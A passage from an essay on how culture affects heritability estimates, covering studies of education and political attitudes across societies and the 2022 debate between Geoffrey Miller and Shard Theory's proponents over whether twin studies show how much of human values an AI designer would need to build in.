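The collapse of communism in Europe changed whole societies in a few years. Kaili Rimfeld and others expected genes to matter more for education in independent Estonia, where success should depend more on individual ability, than under Soviet rule. Genetic differences explained about 2 percent of the variance in educational success in the Soviet era and about 6 percent after independence. (Both figures come from DNA, which usually gives lower estimates than twins do.)

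It is less clear that a theory of cultural uniformity would have predicted the direction of the change, since arguments for either direction seem reasonable without the data. Soviet schools followed a central plan, and one might have expected this to make children's environments more alike and so raise the genetic share. Rimfeld instead reasoned that the Soviet system gave ability less weight or, in Uchiyama and colleagues' terms, masked genetic differences.

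Germany offers a better comparison, because only the East changed its system at reunification. *Polygenic Associations With Educational Attainment in East Versus West Germany* covers 1,930 people aged 25 to 85 and uses a polygenic score for education. Before reunification, the score was about as strongly associated with educational attainment in the socialist East as in the West, but afterwards the association became stronger in the East.

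The rise fits the Estonian result, but the similarity before reunification does not fit the idea that socialism weakens the influence of genes on education. Comparing two regions over the same period makes it less likely that the rise only reflects differences between generations. The researchers also repeated the analysis with a genetic score for height and found little evidence that genetic associations were changing in general. However, they measured the strength of an association, which can change without heritability changing by the same amount.

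Hungary had a communist government too. In *Genetic effects on educational attainment in Hungary*, Péter Ujma and others compared people in Budapest with an English sample recruited in the same way. The range of education in the data was restricted, partly because some participants were still studying. After correcting for this, they found that the effects of the DNA score were not significantly lower in Budapest. The sample was small, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

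Uchiyama and colleagues conclude from a wider set of studies that genes tend to explain more of the variance in education as opportunities become more equal. They also mention contrary evidence from an analysis by Karri Silventoinen and others of 28 groups of twins. Heritability also doesn't always change when living conditions change a lot. In the study of twins born between 1886 and 1994, the heritability of height showed no clear trend, though diets and medicine improved greatly over that period.

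### Political attitudes

For political attitudes, Uchiyama and colleagues rely on a comparison of ages, not of generations or countries. The comparison comes from Hatemi and others, who found that identical twins become more alike than fraternal twins only after leaving home. While children live with their parents, each pair of twins learns from a different household. Later they learn from friends, teachers and the media, which differ less from one pair to another, so genetic differences begin to show.

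If this is right, heritability should rise later in Italy and Croatia, where people leave their parents' homes after the age of 30 on average, than in the United States. Comparing these countries would be a good test, because if genes simply begin to affect politics at about 20, they should do so in Italy as well. But the rise with age may not be general enough to rely on, since Kandler and colleagues found no significant increase in the heritability of authoritarianism among young Germans.

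Alford and colleagues directly compared Virginia and Australia, and found that the average heritability of reactions to a dozen political phrases was almost the same. But both are rich, English-speaking democracies, so Uchiyama and colleagues would not expect a large difference. A harder test would follow one attitude through a change in norms, by comparing twins who grew up before, during and after the change. If acceptance of divorce spread the way the obedience movement did in Arden, its heritability should be lowest while the country is evenly split.

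### The commentaries

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 29 commentaries and a reply. Several commentators doubted that heritability was worth predicting at all. Agustín Fuentes and Kevin Bird titled their commentary *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure of complex human behavioral processes*. *The dubious precision and utility of heritability estimates* (2022) recommends that science move away from such estimates because the methods for deriving them have problems, people misuse them, and they can encourage mistaken and harmful intuitions.

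Shuker and Dickins (2022), in *Measuring heritability*, make a narrower objection. They agree that cultural variation can affect heritability, but they think we should not expect any estimate to generalise, since each is specific to its context. Uchiyama and colleagues partly agree. They write that heritability is not a property of a trait in itself, and they do not expect a figure from Sweden to hold in Pakistan. But they think someone who knew enough about both cultures could predict which figure would be higher. The mixed results on education suggest that such predictions are still difficult.

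Other commentators wanted to take the approach further. *The evolutionary dance between culture, genes, and everything in between* (2022) supports measuring culture more completely, as a way to uncover genetic effects that are now hidden. Waring, Wood and Xue, in *Culture is Reducing Genetic Heritability and Superseding Genetic Adaptation*, add a separate term for cultural variance:

heritability = genetic variance / (genetic + cultural + environmental variance)

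Medicine protects people from disease, so their exposure to it and their immunity genes affect their health less, while the health system they belong to affects it more. In an invented example, the genetic variance falls from 40 to 20, the environmental variance falls from 60 to 30, and the cultural variance rises from 0 to 30, so heritability falls from 40 to 25 percent.

Waring and colleagues expect heritability to fall over the long term, though not for every trait. They point out that people in complex societies specialise, so learning from others can make them more varied instead of more alike. Lower heritability would also weaken the effect of natural selection on genes, leaving culture as the main way humans adapt. As evidence, they cite the growth of technology and institutions for producing food, defending groups and protecting health, rather than a series of falling heritability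 estimates. This growth need not increase the cultural variance within a society, since a new vaccine that everyone receives does not make people differ.

Behaviour geneticists had already accepted much of the argument. They knew about locality and interaction, and that heritability rises when environments become more alike. Harden had proposed using heritability to compare how much opportunity societies offer. Uchiyama and colleagues acknowledge that the basic point is "neither new nor surprising", but claim originality for predicting how the cultural environment will change. Byrne and Olson (2023), who both worked on the reading study, urge other behaviour geneticists to design research that shows how heritability depends on context, and to state this dependence in their reports. They warn that readers may otherwise think heritable traits cannot change.

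Uchiyama and colleagues titled their reply *Integrating cultural evolution and behavioral genetics*, which was also the aim of their original article. In that article they also made the stronger claim that behaviour genetics underestimates culture's contribution under most conditions. Their model does not establish this, because showing an underestimate would require some other way to measure culture's contribution.

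## The argument over Shard Theory: does heritability show how much of human values is innate?

In October 2022 Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, brought the heritability of values into a dispute about AI. He criticised Shard Theory, which holds that people learn nearly all their values, starting from a small set of innate rewards. Miller thought that twin studies contradicted this. The theory's creators and several others replied, and much of the argument was about what we can learn from a heritability estimate about the origin of values.

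### Why alignment researchers want a short recipe

Nobody can write a complete list of what people value, so AI designers cannot program one into an AI. If a few innate drives and a general ability to learn are enough to turn a newborn into an adult with human values, designers could build something similar and let the AI learn the rest. If the genome encodes many specialised motives, or if children have to absorb a large body of culture, designers would need to supply much more.

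Human values probably have aspects that nobody has noticed, so Quintin Pope, who developed Shard Theory with Alex Turner, would rather imitate the process that forms them than try to measure them and train an AI to match. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared alignment to reproducing a painting. A photograph captures the colours more exactly than a second painter could, but the second painter also reproduces things the photographer never thought of recording, such as the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint.

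The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that engineers usually decide what they want from a product and design it to do that. He asked whether alignment researchers could look for a method that works for any goal. Pope doubted that such a method exists for neural networks.

Anyone who wants to copy the process has to know what goes into it. We can call everything needed to produce human values the value generator. It consists of the genome, the learning process the genome builds, and the experience and culture that people learn from. In Pope's analogy, experience and culture correspond to art school, which the second painter has probably attended. An AI whose designers left out one of these components could end up with very different values.

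### Simple rewards and learned values

Pope and Turner published the main statement of Shard Theory, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, in September 2022, when Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University and Turner was a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The theory draws on reinforcement learning, in which a system becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a reward. In their example, a person sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward centre, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This creates an influence on later decisions in similar situations. Pope and Turner call such influences shards, and they think human values consist of them.

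According to Pope and Turner, human values grow out of "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry" rather than being "an incredibly complicated, genetically hard-coded set of drives". Shard Theory also assumes that most circuits in the brain start with largely random connections and are learned from scratch.

Turner had defended this assumption two months earlier in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. The genome can connect a detector for cute faces to nerve cells in the retina because it builds those cells in a predictable place, but it cannot connect circuits to learned concepts in this way, such as the idea of death or the belief that someone has a higher status, because each brain stores them in different neurons. Turner infers that the genome specifies fairly simple machinery, which then produces values as a person learns.

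Shard Theory owes much to Steve Byrnes, the AI safety researcher whose account of adoption studies appeared earlier. Adam Marblestone described Byrnes's model of the brain in the magazine Asterisk in 2025. In this model, a learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds a model of the world from experience. A steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by evolution and supplies rewards for things such as food, warmth, play and company.

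It is hard to explain how fixed circuits can reward people for things the circuits cannot recognise. Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The shame depends on innate circuits, but those circuits contain no concept of a scientist, which people in modern industrial societies learn. Byrnes proposes that the brain has many "thought assessors", which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. A baby laughs when tickled because innate circuits detect a slight danger in an otherwise safe situation. An assessor learns which other situations produce laughter, and in time the child also laughs at jokes. Marblestone says that neuroscience supports parts of this model, but that its details are far from validated.

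Byrnes guesses that describing the innate rewards would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, so he would not call them crude. He guesses that describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions of lines. If he is roughly right, the innate rewards are intricate, but their description is still short enough to copy.

### Miller's argument

Miller described Shard Theory as a relatively "Blank Slate" view of human values. His argument from behaviour genetics has six steps:

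1. According to Shard Theory, genes supply only a few simple reward systems, which are much the same in everyone, and people learn their other values.
2. If this is true, people's values should differ because of differences in their families, social lives, culture and media.
3. Twin, adoption and DNA studies find that nearly every value that differs between people, and that researchers can measure reliably, is moderately heritable. The shared environment often has little influence.
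4. The shared environment includes everything "shared by children growing up in the same household and culture".
5. So genes explain a good part of the differences between adults' values, and upbringing and culture explain much less than people thought.
6. Shard Theory is therefore inconsistent with the evidence, especially in assuming that most brain circuits are learned from scratch.

The definition of the shared environment mistakenly includes the words "and culture". If a whole sample has grown up in one culture, that culture adds nothing to C. Without those words, Miller could still have concluded that differences between families often matter less than people expect, but nothing about what all the families had in common.

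Miller supported the claim that values are heritable by listing many traits, including tastes in food, preferences in partners, vegetarianism, sensitivity to justice, political views and religiousness. He also cited the meta-analysis of fifty years of twin studies, and said that the shared environment, in which he included "local culture", usually had negligible effects. However, the same meta-analysis reported an above-average shared-environment effect for social values.

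Miller knew that heritability concerns variation. He wrote that behaviour genetics had always tried to explain differences in traits, not how a trait develops in a person. He was right, but this undermines his last step, because the assumption that brain circuits are learned from scratch is a claim about development.

### The correction, and what the numbers are for

The commenter tailcalled pointed out the mistake, writing that culture "affects the mean values, not the individual differences in values within a culture". This is a little too strong, since some cultural differences within a country do appear in twin studies, but it is true of everything that the whole sample has learned.

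Tailcalled had also asked for DNA studies of values. Miller listed studies of traits such as risk tolerance, cannabis use and sexual orientation, in a reply he called preliminary. He agreed that no good studies of political, religious or moral views existed yet. He did not address the point about culture.

Miller had written that the heritability of general intelligence in adults was over 0.70. Kaj Sotala, another reader, asked the more basic question of what this meant in practice, apart from showing that genes have some influence. Sotala knew it did not mean that genes determine 70 percent of a person's intelligence, but was confused about what it did mean.

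Miller answered with practical uses of heritability findings. He argued that people who want children should pay attention to heritable traits when they choose a partner, and that parents can relax because they have less influence over how their children turn out than they fear. He added that an expensive private school will probably do little for a child's intelligence, and that parents may one day choose between embryos by their predicted traits. He returned to the first two uses in a journal commentary, *Benefits of hereditarian insights for mate choice and parenting* (Miller, 2023).

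Each of these uses concerns a choice between options that already exist in one society. Miller acknowledged this when he wrote that parenting makes little difference "within the range of parenting observable in one's population". Within that range, his advice is reasonable for many traits. But an AI designer cannot use the figures to work out how much of human values would remain without any upbringing.

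Another commenter objected that heritability is only an upper limit on the effect of genes. Miller replied that estimates are often too low, because random errors in measuring a trait count as environment. He was right about measurement error, but correcting for it cannot recover effects shared by everyone in the study, which are removed when the mean is subtracted.

### How values can be both learned and heritable

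Pope was surprised that anyone took Shard Theory for a blank-slate view. His rough guess was that genes explain about half the variance in a typical trait, including values. He said the theory describes how genes influence values and does not predict any particular heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

Innate rewards need not be the same in everyone, which answers Miller's second step. Pope cited fox domestication as an example. Breeders could select for tameness only because foxes already differed genetically, and Pope thinks some of those differences were in their reward circuitry. If people also differ innately in what they find rewarding, they will learn different values from the same surroundings, and identical twins will tend to learn similar ones.

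Genes can also affect how well people learn. When an earlier critic brought up twin studies, Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable although our ancestors had little use for it. Genetic differences may affect how quickly or accurately the relevant parts of the brain learn, though the genome probably doesn't encode circuits for algebra itself. A skill can therefore be heritable even if nobody acquires it without being taught.

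Miller's other evidence fits this picture too. He cited brain scans showing genetic influences throughout the cortex, not only in the older regions that handle reward. Pope replied that "random" starting connections can still follow a pattern that varies with the genome. Engineers can set a neural network's initial random numbers in several ways. The choice affects how the network learns, but none of the methods gives it any knowledge.

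Miller also argued that if genes only set up a reward system before birth, heritability should fall as children learn from the world, whereas for many traits it rises. Byrnes and Pope both thought learning would make heritability rise. Byrnes imagined a girl called Alice whose innate rewards would make her sympathetic to authoritarian ideas. As a sheltered child, she never hears any. As an adult, she meets more people, reads more and comes across an argument for authoritarianism that appeals to her. Only then do her genes affect her politics.

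The example fits poorly with the German twin study, which found no significant rise in the heritability of authoritarianism between the ages of about 15 and 27. Byrnes also admits he does not know what kind of innate reward could have this effect. Still, Alice's case shows how genes could influence a belief that she gets from other people. If nobody in her society had ever defended authoritarian government, she would have had to invent the idea herself.

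Miller was not fully persuaded. He thought Shard Theory neglected the question evolutionary psychologists start with: what problem did a motive evolve to solve? Jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators approaching from behind, and in Miller's view these eyes encode a fear of death without any concept of it. He also thought Turner was arguing from a failure of imagination, since genes also build hands even though nobody understands how. Turner agreed that evolution had shaped people to be afraid when death seems likely, and denied only that the genome could specify a circuit that responds to the abstract thought of death. Miller still warned against using arguments about neurons to make strong claims about what evolution can do, while Turner thought they agreed on most points.

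Part of Miller's case holds up against all these replies. Genetic differences do influence abstract values, including opinions on school prayer and how much injustice bothers people, and any theory of values has to include some way for this to happen. A version of Shard Theory in which everyone starts with the same rewards and ways of learning would be false. Designers who hope to reproduce how humans form values would therefore have to decide whose reward system to imitate, or how to combine several, because there isn't a single human one.

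But another of Miller's proposals repeats his mistake about culture. He suggested that AI systems could one day predict people's values from their DNA and their relatives, and compare this "genetic prior" with the values they express. A large mismatch might mean that education had freed a person from instinct, or that propaganda had alienated the person from it. To turn DNA into a score, such a system needs data on people. If the data come from Belmont, the imaginary society where the average score for obedience is 70, it will predict 70 for a person with average genes. If the data come from Arden, it will predict 30 for the same DNA. The genetic prior therefore includes whatever the people in the data had learned. A Belmonter who came to think like an Ardener would seem alienated from his genes only because the system was trained on Belmonters.

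### The opposite mistake

Miller used a low estimate for the effect of shared environment (C) to argue that the genome contributes more than Shard Theory allows. One could also argue from the same estimate that producing human values requires only a few things. On this argument, if C is close to zero, culture adds little, so a human genome and a human way of learning would produce human values in almost any surroundings. AI designers could then copy those two and ignore the rest.

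Nobody in this dispute makes that argument outright. The closest claim is that what parents, teachers and town officials do for children has little or no effect on the adults those children become. Byrnes (2025) calls this the "bio-determinist child-rearing rule of thumb", describes it as a "vibe" one gets from reading Judith Harris, Steven Pinker and Bryan Caplan, and hopes that nobody would state it without qualification. The claim is also about child-rearing, so someone would have to confuse child-rearing with culture to get from it to the short recipe.

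That confusion is easy to fall into. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, which appeared a few months after Miller's critique, Byrnes defends two beliefs that many people think are incompatible. The first is that genes predict much about people's personalities, while parents have little lasting effect within the normal range of upbringing. The second is that people develop their beliefs, goals and preferences through reinforcement learning during their lives. Byrnes reconciles them by suggesting that people keep trying out ways of living until they find those that suit their innate rewards. A hasty reader might conclude that only the rewards and the learning matter.

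Byrnes's explanation of why parents have so little control shows why this would be hasty. Parents may praise a child for obedience a few times a day. They cannot see the child's thoughts, so they sometimes reward the wrong thing, and the child may not enjoy the praise. A child who finds defiance rewarding might have defiant thoughts 3,000 times a day and enjoy every one. This is a good reason to doubt that parents can instil whatever values they like in their children, but a much weaker reason to doubt the influence of a whole society, since some innate rewards concern other people. In Marblestone's account, the steering subsystem directs children's attention to the faces, voices and behaviour of those around them. The more a child's innate rewards depend on what other people do and approve of, the more the child's values will depend on who those people are.

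Byrnes also gives evidence of culture's influence. To show that adults continue to learn, he points out that almost everybody in the United States used to oppose gay marriage and almost nobody does now. He exaggerates both the past opposition and the present acceptance, but the change was large and took only a few decades. Americans' innate rewards cannot have changed much in that time, but the arguments they heard, the laws they lived under and the number of openly gay people they knew did. In 2025, in addition to his caveat about experiences that nearly everyone has, he warned that twin and adoption studies offer no direct information about the effects of new cultural trends.

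Byrnes calls another influence "seeding ideas". Only about one American in 100,000 lives in Churubusco, a small town in Indiana, but a child who grows up there is far more likely to live there as an adult. Indoctrination isn't necessary; the child knows that the town exists and what life there is like. Byrnes is discussing what parents can do, but societies also determine which options people know about. Someone whose innate rewards would have made monastic life deeply satisfying will not become a monk in a society that has never had monasteries, and a twin study within that society could not detect this effect.

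Miller comes closer than Byrnes to saying that culture adds little. He wrote that most of the fundamental values we would want AI systems to have are common to most mammals and do not depend on human culture. He based this claim on evolutionary biology, and a low C would not support it. The claim may be true of caring for one's young or avoiding pain, but it is harder to believe of keeping promises to strangers or giving an accused person a fair trial.

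### Two hundred norms

Suppose a society has 200 norms. Everyone accepts 180 of them, such as a ban on selling one's children. People disagree about the other 20, and the average person accepts ten of them. The number of disputed norms a person accepts is 50 percent heritable, and the shared environment has no effect on it.

Twin researchers who ask about the 20 disputed norms will report an A of 50 percent, a C of zero and an E of 50 percent. If they ask about all 200, every score goes up by 180, which leaves the variance and therefore the estimates unchanged.

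Nothing so far specifies where the 180 universal norms come from. Here are three possibilities, with invented figures for how much information each would require. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Suppose each norm takes 1,000 bits to specify, and a few general drives, such as wanting company and approval, together take 5,000.

| Origin of the 180 universal norms | Bits from the genome | Bits from culture | Heritability of the disputed norms |
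|---|---|---|---|
| Genes build in each norm separately | 180,000 | 0 | 50% |
| Children have a few drives and learn each norm from other people | 5,000 | 180,000 | 50% |
| Children have a few drives and work out each norm from experiences that any human life provides | 5,000 | 0 | 50% |

The twin data are identical in all three rows, but which row is true would matter a great deal to an AI designer. If children work out the norms for themselves, the designer needs to supply only 5,000 bits. If genes build in each norm, the designer has to supply 36 times as much and must first find it in the genome. If children learn the norms from others, even a perfect copy of the innate drives would leave out nearly all of the information needed.

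Someone who took the 50 percent as a measure of innateness would conclude that half of this society's values are innate, which would be wrong in every row. The figure doesn't even show how much of the 20 disputed norms is innate, since people may have learned those from others too and differ only in how readily they accepted them.

As the example shows, heritability cannot measure the length of the recipe because it is a ratio of variances. The recipe's length depends on how much information someone would have to supply to produce human values, including the values everyone shares. Adding another hundred universal norms would make the recipe longer, unless children could work them out unaided, but heritability would stay at 50 percent.

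### How much fits in a genome

Another of Pope's arguments for learning does concern information. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which limits how much information the brain can get from it. Pope concluded that most of the brain must be learned from scratch.

Each base pair can take one of four forms and so holds two bits, which means the genome holds at most about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Byrnes puts the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, at around 100 trillion. Even if each synapse stored one bit, the brain would hold more than 16,000 times as much information as the genome, so the genome cannot contain a separate instruction for every synapse. Miller agreed, and said nobody had claimed otherwise.

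Pope's argument overlooks that a short program can produce an enormous amount of output, as one reply pointed out. A few lines of code can calculate a trillion digits of pi, and a genome could likewise use one instruction to build millions of similar circuits. The limit applies only to detail that no shorter set of instructions could generate. Pope's argument holds for this kind of detail, which the brain must get from experience or from chance events as it grows.

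Values may need very little of that capacity, since the 180,000 bits for the universal norms would take up only 0.003 percent of it. Most of the genome has nothing to do with wiring the brain, but even if only 1 percent were available for this, the norms would fill just 0.3 percent of that part. The size of the genome therefore cannot rule out a large set of innate values. Turner's argument about where the brain stores its concepts is the better objection, because it would apply to a genome of any size.

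The limit also doesn't show that people learn their values from culture. Much of what a brain learns is about how objects move, what faces look like and how to control its own limbs. Miller cited the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who argued in the 1980s that the genome leaves out whatever a child can count on finding in the world. He compared this with the lungs, which need air of a certain composition and pressure to grow properly, though it would be odd to say that they learn their structure from the air.

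The comparison works well for gravity, which is the same for every child, but less well for norms, because a child in Lamalera grows up with rules for dividing a whale and a child in Ohio does not. Miller acknowledged that people now store much more useful information outside their genes than they did before cultural traditions began to accumulate. The designer in the 200-norm example needs to know how much of the value generator consists of such traditions, and cannot work that out from the size of the genome.

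Marblestone suggests that neuroscientists might learn more about the innate part by comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, and by trying to find out which signals lead a brain to form a concept such as friendliness. He warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligent machine. If large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model may have little relevance to AI safety.

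Even if this research succeeded, designers would still need to find out what the innate rewards produce in different cultures. Language models learn from human writing, so their designers supply a good deal of culture even if they don't plan to, though knowing a norm is not the same as caring about it. The mistake about C would do more harm in a project that tried to produce human values from innate rewards alone, for example by training AI agents in a simulated world without human writing or human company. The agents might have rewards just like ours and still never acquire the norms that our ancestors took thousands of years to work out.
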